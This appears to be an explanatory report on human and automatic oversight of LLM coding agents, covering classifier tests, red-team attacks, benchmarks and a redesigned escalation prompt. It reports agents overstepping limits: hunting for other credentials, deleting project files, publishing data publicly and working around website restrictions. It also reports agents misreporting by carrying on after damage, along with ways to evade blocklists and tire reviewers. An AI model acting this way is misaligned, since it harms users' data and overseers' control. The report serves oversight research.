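In a job with 1,000 ordinary actions, the quick check alone would wrongly block about 85, while the full two-stage classifier would wrongly block about four. But the full classifier also misses more of the dangerous actions. Its miss rate was measured on only 52 cases of overeager behaviour, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

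In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. People also misread each other's instructions, but a colleague about to overwrite the history would probably check first.

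### Comparing the classifier with people

Anthropic then compared the classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. In each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and approving the command did no harm.

The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

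These testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so programmers at work may be more careful. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the idea that people start approving out of habit. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the people who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early.

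Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did much better than Anthropic's testers, but half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, while the testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People are more likely to miss something when it is rare (the low prevalence effect), which probably explains some of the difference.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

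Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tried to defeat the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a set that Anthropic hadn't seen. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

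Trajectory Labs, another company that Anthropic commissioned, tested planted instructions in 72 scenarios, each repeated 10 times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks switched off, the average success rate was only 0.09%. If this average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted almost all of the attacks without auto mode, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds.

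Anthropic has a commercial interest in an agent that needs less supervision, and it ran or commissioned all of these tests. Even so, the gap in the controlled experiment is large enough to support the main claim about clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What remains for the user to decide

When the classifier blocks an action, the model receives the reason and can try a safer approach. The user can see recently blocked actions and approve any that were blocked by mistake. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to permission prompts until the user approves an action. If the classifier doesn't return a decision, the action doesn't run.

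Users can also influence the classifier through conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks code uploads that its usual rules would allow. If the user sets a condition for lifting the block, the agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. But the block can disappear if Claude Code drops the message when shortening a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

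The classifier interprets permission more narrowly. If someone writes "you can force-push" without naming a branch (a separate line of work on the code), the agent isn't authorized to overwrite one. An approval normally covers one action, so the agent needs a new approval for the next one. This makes a casual remark less likely to authorize something its writer didn't intend.

Auto mode also nudges Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, although Claude still asks if the user's instructions depend on it. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's February study, which called stops by the agent "an important kind of oversight" and encouraged other developers to train models to ask. A classifier can replace a person who checks whether a command is dangerous, but it can't determine which of two designs the user would prefer.

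Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Most of the interruptions that were eliminated were probably routine permission prompts. Anthropic hasn't published a separate figure for clarifying questions, so it's unclear whether useful ones have disappeared too.

### A statistical rule for asking

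A harness can trigger permission prompts with fixed rules, but deciding when to ask a clarifying question requires estimating whether the model has understood the task. Models can be confidently wrong, so the probabilities they give aren't a safe guide by themselves. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) used conformal prediction to turn those probabilities into a rule for when to ask, with a statistical guarantee.

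Suppose a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. An LLM lists possible actions and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every action whose probability reaches a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot performs it. Otherwise, it asks the person for help.

The threshold comes from earlier tasks for which people have marked the correct action. Let N be the number of those tasks and ε the acceptable chance that the robot drops the correct action from its list. The developers rank the probabilities that the LLM gave to the correct actions, from lowest to highest. The threshold is the kth lowest, where:

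k = ε(N + 1), rounded down

Suppose that in nine earlier tasks, the LLM gave the correct action probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. If ε is 20%, then k = 0.2 × (9 + 1) = 2, and the threshold is the second-lowest probability, 0.30.

Now the LLM gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35. Both are above 0.30, so the robot asks which one to use. If there had been only a plastic bowl, and the LLM had given it 0.90, the robot would have used it without asking.

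The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new task comes from the same mix as the nine earlier ones, the probability of its correct action is equally likely to take any of the 10 places in a combined ranking. The robot drops the correct action only if its probability takes one of the two lowest places, which happens at most 20% of the time. So:

P(the robot keeps the correct action) ≥ 1 − ε

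This holds even if the LLM's probabilities are badly calibrated, which is the method's main advantage. A poor model just leads to more questions, because the threshold has to be lower to keep the correct actions. A stricter guarantee also leads to more questions and needs more data. With nine tasks, ε can't go below 10% unless the robot keeps every action, and an ε of 5% requires at least 19.

The guarantee is an average over all tasks, so the error rate can be much higher on tasks where the robot acts alone. Suppose the robot acts without asking in 40% of tasks and always succeeds when it asks a person for help. It could then get half of the tasks it does alone wrong and still stay within the 20% limit overall.

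The method also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the list includes a suitable action, or at least "none of these". Most importantly, new tasks have to resemble the earlier ones. Ren and colleagues extended the method to multi-step tasks by calibrating it on whole sequences of actions, but new sequences also have to come from the same mix as those used for calibration.

These assumptions would fit a coding agent poorly, because its possible actions are practically unlimited and its users keep bringing new kinds of projects. A company would also need to recalibrate the threshold whenever it changed the model. And unlike the ask-or-act rule, the method ignores how much a question would burden the user and how much harm a mistake would do. It would better suit a repetitive office task, such as sorting invoices into a few fixed categories.

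### Whether models notice missing information

Several benchmarks from 2025 tested whether models ask when a task leaves something out. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models logic puzzles, planning problems and school maths problems that each lacked one necessary fact. The models had to choose the question that would supply it. The leading models did well on the maths but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time on the logic and planning problems. They sometimes chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts.

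In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to Claude Code's work. They removed details from real reports of software problems and let agents question a simulated user who had the full version. The models struggled to tell complete reports from incomplete ones. When they did ask about incomplete reports, their performance improved by up to 74% compared with working alone.

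*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with simulated users who revealed their travel preferences gradually. On average, the models' final answers met all of a user's wishes only 20% of the time. Even the best models discovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking.

Developers have released several generations of models since these tests, so current agents may do much better. Simulated users also answer immediately and don't get annoyed, which makes asking seem like less of a burden than it is. A model that asked about every detail could score well on discovering preferences even if real users would find it unbearable to work with.

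Permission checks do little to prevent this kind of failure. If an agent wrongly assumes that a user wants a direct flight, each search it runs is harmless, so there is no reason for a classifier to block any of them. The user discovers the mistake only when they see the result.

### Working around an obstacle

Agents can also fail to ask when the obstacle is obvious. Anthropic's engineering post describes an agent that hit a login error and searched the computer for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. Another, told to cancel a user's job, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In a more recent case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that attempt and asked the user what to do next.

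Anthropic reported a larger group of cases in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including some US government agencies' sites. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

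These cases differ from the failure in the benchmarks. A model that reliably asks which Martin should receive an invoice might still look for another way in when a website refuses access. The pressure to finish a task may make this more likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which deals with incidents in cybersecurity testing, explains that such tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. A test that scores only whether the agent reached its goal gives no credit for stopping to report that it was blocked.

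The October report collects cases in which something went wrong, so it can't show how often Claude met a restriction and stopped as it should have. To find that out, Anthropic would have to count every time Claude met a restriction, including the times it asked for help or gave up.

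## Designing an escalation channel for LLM agents

Suppose an LLM agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and finds 4,000 that look like duplicates. Before deleting them, it prompts the user with "Proceed with cleanup?" The user can say yes without knowing which records would be deleted. Experience with robotaxi remote assistance suggests ways to improve this request, but not every lesson from driving applies to database work.

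### How far the comparison holds

A robotaxi sends only a few types of request, so engineers can prepare a screen and a set of answers for each, but an agent can write almost any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that rules against particular commands are easy to get around. If a harness blocks the usual command for deleting a file, for example, the agent can delete the file with a line of Python.

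A short list of request types for agents would therefore have to describe effects, such as deleting, sending or spending. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a language model to sort software tools by what they can do. On 100 new tools, the model's main label matched the human one 90% of the time. But when Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, 14% of the tools it should have stopped got through. Yan concludes that this sorting isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

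When a car is unsure what to do, it can usually stop before it does any harm, but a single command from an agent can do lasting damage. Of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues that show whether the user could recover, 40% describe at least some permanent loss. The share is probably lower for ordinary mistakes, because people are more likely to report disasters.

Robotaxi companies also train the people who answer and try to keep them attentive. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach during shifts, and Tesla's software checks for inattentive operators, according to their letters to Markey. But an agent's user usually has other work to do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of these, 57% said they watch their agents' output and intervene when needed. Among those who carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% said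 they still often approve at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. These figures are self-reported, though few people are likely to overstate how careless they are.

Agents have some advantages over cars. An agent waiting for an answer usually blocks nobody, although the wait can be expensive if the company has frozen its old database while moving to a new one and can't take orders. An agent can also gather more evidence before it asks, and it can often rehearse an action before committing to it, whereas a car can't test a left turn and then undo it.

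Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that makes such rehearsals routine. It holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and it shows the agent what each command did. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less input from the user. YoloFS covers files on one computer, not a live customer database. Databases have a similar tool called a transaction, which groups changes so that a program can cancel them all before they take effect.

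The robotaxi evidence is therefore most useful for understanding delays, queues and outdated answers, which cause trouble whoever answers. It is a weaker guide to how carefully an agent's user will read a request, and offers little on undoing an action, which is often the better solution for software.

### What "Proceed with cleanup?" leaves out

The request presents "duplicate" as a fact and doesn't explain how the agent identified the records. "Cleanup" could mean merging them, hiding them or permanently deleting them. Zhong and colleagues describe a real case in which a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

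Suppose the company has 200,000 customers, and the agent has listed every record that shares an email address with another. The list mixes three different groups.

| Records | What the database shows | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 | Identical to another record, created within two minutes last night | The agent's import restarted after a network fault and copied them twice |
| 520 | Same name, email address and date of birth as an older record, with orders on both | One customer opened two accounts |
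| 80 | Same email address, different first names | Couples or families share an address |

Deleting the 3,400 would do no harm, but deleting the 520 would lose order histories, and deleting the 80 would remove real customers. The user can only say yes, which approves all three deletions, or no, which leaves the new database full of accidental copies.

### One fact per question

A better request would separate the facts from the permission, and would ask only about facts that the agent can't establish itself.

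The agent doesn't need to ask a person about the 3,400 copies. The import log shows that the job ran twice, and the old database still holds the originals. The harness can let the agent remove records that its own import created if the harness checks the list against the log. This check matters because, in a case Zhong and colleagues found, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code.

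The 80 shared addresses aren't worth a question either, so the agent should leave those records alone. At 20 seconds each, checking them would take the user about 27 minutes. Suppose half are duplicates, and each one left in the database later wastes a minute of someone's time. Even perfect answers would then save only 40 minutes, so asking would gain at most 13 minutes and risk deleting a customer's record by mistake.

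That leaves the 520 customers with two accounts. The evidence already shows that each pair of accounts belongs to one person, so the open question is about company policy: "When a customer has two accounts, should the migration combine them or keep both?"

This rule rests mostly on reasoning. The school bus prompt in Austin shows how a "No" becomes ambiguous when a question combines two facts, but the NTSB hasn't found that the wording caused the wrong answer. The rule also means more questions whenever an agent needs several facts, and a tired user may read each of them less carefully than a single one.

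### Evidence that the agent doesn't choose

The user needs evidence to answer, and the agent shouldn't select it. The agent can submit the list of records and its proposed change. The harness then runs fixed, read-only queries on the database. They count the records, group them by creation date and by which fields differ, find the orders that belong to them, and look up the date of the last backup. The user also sees their original instruction. The agent can add a comment, which the screen labels as the agent's own.

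Showing a few random examples isn't enough. If the harness picked ten of the original 4,000 records at random, there would be about a 20% chance that all ten came from the 3,400 harmless copies:

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

There would be an 82% chance that none of them came from the 80 shared addresses. Counts by group reveal both problems immediately. If the agent picked the examples, it could show ten harmless copies every time without saying anything false.

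This rule has the strongest support from evidence about LLM agents. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved less than half as many unsafe requests when the screen gave full details organized around the action's effect as when it gave a short description. Zhong and colleagues found that existing prompts show commands instead of their effects. An agent's own account is a poor substitute, because the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that recorded its reaction.

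Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspect diffs, which list the exact changes to a file, are less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. A survey can't establish that inspecting diffs causes this, because developers who are already careful may be more likely to inspect them.

Developers have to write and maintain the queries for each kind of change, which is the main drawback. Requests also take longer to read, about twice as long in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

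### "Cannot tell" and two kinds of "no"

The user may be an IT contractor who doesn't know whether the company wants one account per customer. If the only answers were "combine" and "keep both", the contractor would have to guess, and the agent would treat the guess as company policy. A "cannot tell" answer would let the harness send the question to someone in sales.

A refusal can also be ambiguous, because the user may be rejecting one action or an entire approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents at work and surveyed another 115. Their paper, *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommends that permission systems distinguish between the two kinds of refusal. If the user rejects a deletion command without explaining why, the agent may try to reach the same result with a different command. An answer such as "stop removing duplicates" would prevent this if the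 harness enforces it.

The recommendation is based on user reports rather than a test of such buttons. The argument for offering "cannot tell" is based only on reasoning, because none of the robotaxi companies has published how often its assistants are unsure. People might overuse this answer, but a company can spot that by comparing how often different people choose it for similar requests.

### A safe default and an expiry time

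If nobody answers, the agent should copy both accounts unchanged and carry on with the rest of the migration. The company can combine the accounts next week. Stopping the whole migration could leave the company unable to take orders, even though it might look more cautious.

The robotaxi evidence supports this rule. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars waited for answers at dark traffic lights and added to the jams, whereas Aurora designs its trucks to pull off the road if nobody responds. The opposite danger is carrying on without an answer, and Claude Code users complained when the agent did this. For each type of request, a designer therefore has to choose a default that is harmless even if nobody ever answers. In this example, the default leaves a few hundred accounts untidy.

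An answer can also arrive too late. Suppose the user approves the change on Monday after seeing evidence from Friday, and suppose each account changes once a year on average. Of the 1,040 accounts in the 520 pairs, the expected number that have changed in three days is:

1,040 × (1 − e^(−3/365)) ≈ 8.5

One of those customers may have opened a dispute about an order, and the merge could confuse that dispute. After just an hour, there is an 11% chance that at least one account has changed.

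The harness can detect changes to the accounts by storing a digest of each one, a short code that changes whenever the data does. Just before merging a pair, it recalculates both digests and skips the pair if either differs. The check and the merge have to happen in the same transaction so that nothing can change between them. The approval expires after a set time, and the harness then has to ask again with fresh evidence.

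May Mobility and Motional describe similar checks in their vehicles. Neither has published how many mistakes the checks prevent, but the reasoning behind them is straightforward. They require some extra programming and occasionally lead to a repeated question.

After these changes, the request might look like this:

> When a customer has two accounts, should the migration combine them or keep both?
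>
> This affects 520 customers. Both accounts have the same name, email address and date of birth, and both have orders. The backup is from 6 am today.
>
> Answers: combine / keep both / cannot tell / stop removing duplicates
>
> If you choose "combine", the older account receives all the orders. The newer account goes to an archive, and you can restore it within 30 days.
>
> If nobody answers by 5 pm, the migration will keep both accounts.

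This question takes much longer to read than "Proceed with cleanup?", but it concerns 520 customers instead of 4,000 records, and either answer is easy to reverse. Salerno and colleagues recommend making reversibility clear in this way.

### A second answer before an irreversible step

Before the agent permanently deletes the archived accounts after 30 days, the harness could require approval from a second person, without showing them the first person's answer. The second person should see different evidence, such as a list of archived accounts that customers or staff have tried to open during those 30 days.

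The school bus case shows how much can depend on one wrong answer, but no robotaxi company has reported using a second assistant as a check. The rule therefore rests on reasoning, particularly the earlier calculation that a second answer is valuable only if its errors are mostly independent of the first's.

Asking for a second answer doubles the load for any step that needs one, but these steps should be rare. In Anthropic's sample of other companies' software, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that performs 1,000 actions would need about eight extra answers. The archive reduces the load further by turning 520 separate deletions into one decision a month later.

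A more serious problem is that a second person may be as inattentive as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If two such people reviewed each command independently, at least one would refuse it about 25% of the time:

1 − 0.864² ≈ 0.25

Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. A classifier is therefore the better second check for an obviously dangerous command, such as erasing the whole database. Another person is more useful when the answer depends on internal company knowledge, such as whether an auditor still needs the archived accounts. For someone with no colleague to ask, a longer archive period would be the easiest protection.

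### Grouping and alarms

Asking about 520 pairs one at a time would take hours and encourage the user to approve them by habit. The agent can ask a single question instead because one policy decides all 520 cases. Waymo's regional instruction for blackouts supports this approach, though no other blackout in the public record has tested that instruction.

However, one wrong answer affects every case. The harness can limit the damage by merging 50 pairs and then pausing so that someone can inspect the results. If 5% of the merges were wrong, the first 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one wrong merge.

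Grouping by cause is safer than the "don't ask again" button that many coding agents offer. Zhong and colleagues cite a prompt in which OpenAI's Codex offered to stop asking about a command that replaces text in files. A similar button for deletions could let an agent delete any record in the database without asking. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a harness shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

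Users could also write rules in advance, but Yan's experiment suggests that this helps less than expected. The 35 participants who set standing rules for actions such as spending or deleting chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about, a higher share than participants who had written no rules approved.

A sudden rise in requests should trigger an alarm, because it often has a single unnoticed cause. In this example, the old database contained 600 possible duplicates and the new one contains 4,000. A harness that compared the two numbers would have alerted the person running the migration before the agent proposed deleting anything. That person would then have found the repeated import, which is better than correctly deleting 3,400 records, because the same fault may also have duplicated orders or payments.

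Waymo added an alarm of this kind after the blackout, and Zoox can bring in more staff or move requests to another centre when demand rises. An agent's harness has a simpler option, which is to pause the agent. The rule produces some false alarms, and the harness needs a baseline, which a new project may not have.

Unnecessary requests can also hide an attack by tiring the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes less reliable with each additional one. An attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got through 40% of the time when the harness sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never when it sent 26%. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires, so these percentages don't describe real people.

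### Planted tests and a log

To check whether people read its agents' requests, a company can plant some that they should refuse. This is slow for a single user. If one in 100 prompts is planted, someone who answers 20 a day would see only one test a week. Planted cases can give a faster result when they check one important request. Before combining the 520 pairs, the harness could show the user 20 pairs, including two invented pairs that are clearly different people. If the user accepts an invented pair, the harness explains the mistake and asks them to look again.

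No robotaxi evidence supports this rule, but Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows that planted requests can work for coding agents, at least in a test environment. On real projects they would take up people's time, and some users would resent them. The invented records must never enter the real database, and the harness should reveal each test right after the person answers.

The harness should also log the exact question, what the screen showed and the answer. In the school bus case, the question and answer are public but what the screen showed isn't, so outsiders can't tell whether the image was inadequate or the assistant misjudged it. May Mobility says in its letter that it logs its assistants' proposals and records their screens, but doesn't keep the raw data streamed to them after the session ends. A screen recording preserves what the assistant saw, but may leave out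 other data that was available.

Only 20% of developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit their LLM agents' actions. The harness has to write the log somewhere the agent can't change it, because an agent can delete or overwrite the version history of the project it is working on, as Zhong and colleagues note.

The main drawback of a log is the risk to privacy, because a full record of the deleted accounts would keep the customer data that the company wanted to remove. The harness could instead store the counts, account numbers and digests, and delete the examples after a few months. Investigators would then have less evidence if someone discovered a mistake a year later.

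### Problems the question doesn't mention

The rebuilt request can still leave out a fact that should change the user's answer, and better wording can't fully prevent this. If the company's lawyers have ordered staff to preserve every customer record for a court case, combining accounts would be wrong even though all the evidence on the screen is correct. Nothing in the question would remind the user of the order.

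A strong objection to narrow questions is that agents often go wrong in ways a permission prompt doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. A wrong or overcomplicated approach was a reason for 54%, and changes beyond what they had requested were a reason for 51%. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

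An open text box next to the fixed answers would help a user who remembers the court case. Showing the whole plan before the migration starts might remind a user who has forgotten it, and Claude Code users do reject plans far more often than single actions. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming everything at the end, though that doesn't show that they caught more mistakes. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Yan tested whether a text box helps people raise problems that a request omits. Until someone does, narrow questions are best for details, and an agent should also ask an open question, such as "Is there any reason not to change these records?", before a large job.

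### When an automatic reviewer does better

If tired people approve most dangerous requests, it may seem better not to ask them. Yan's experiment partly supports this argument. In it, 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. In one group, a model reviewed the actions and sent the doubtful ones to the participants. It flagged all seven unrequested actions and three of the 11 requested ones. The participants then approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

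If the harness had blocked every action the model flagged, it would have stopped all the unrequested actions but also more than a quarter of the requested ones, and an agent that can't complete a quarter of its work isn't much use. Participants who reviewed all 18 actions approved 40% of the unrequested ones, so the model's filtering reduced the number of prompts without making people more careful.

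Some of those approvals were reasonable. In the group with the model, 84% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would want. Excluding that action lowers the approval rate from 46% to about 40%. But 36% let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that the task never mentioned, which is harder to defend, although they had nothing to lose in a simulation.

Turan's simulation also suggests asking less often. When the reviewer who tires after 25 requests checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The safest setting sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Because Turan assumed the fatigue and chose unusually difficult actions, the result supports limiting questions but doesn't establish what the limit should be.

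A classifier could detect that the user asked for a migration, not a deletion, and block "Proceed with cleanup?" before anyone saw it, but it couldn't determine whether the company wants to keep two accounts for one customer. The evidence therefore favours using an automatic reviewer to spot dangerous or unrequested actions, and asking a person for facts and preferences that the records don't contain. A person should also be able to overrule the reviewer, but only after seeing the reason for the block, because Yan's participants often approved what the model had correctly flagged.

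### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. An agent that tidies up a customer database probably wouldn't be covered, but one that used the same database to decide who gets a loan probably would.

Article 14 addresses approval by habit by requiring the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. A half-finished database deletion isn't a safe state, so the stop button should cancel the whole transaction.

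Article 14's awareness requirement is modest, because a warning on the screen might make people aware of automation bias without changing what they approve. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, although heavier use could explain part of it. Companies could use planted tests to measure how often overseers miss a bad output, but Article 14 doesn't expressly require them to measure this.

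The article requires a second answer only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule is a legal precedent for requiring second answers when a mistake would be serious, but it is not evidence that second answers prevent mistakes.

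None of these duties applies yet. High-risk systems under Annex III must comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the same dates for the oversight article. Under the original schedule, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need to comply.
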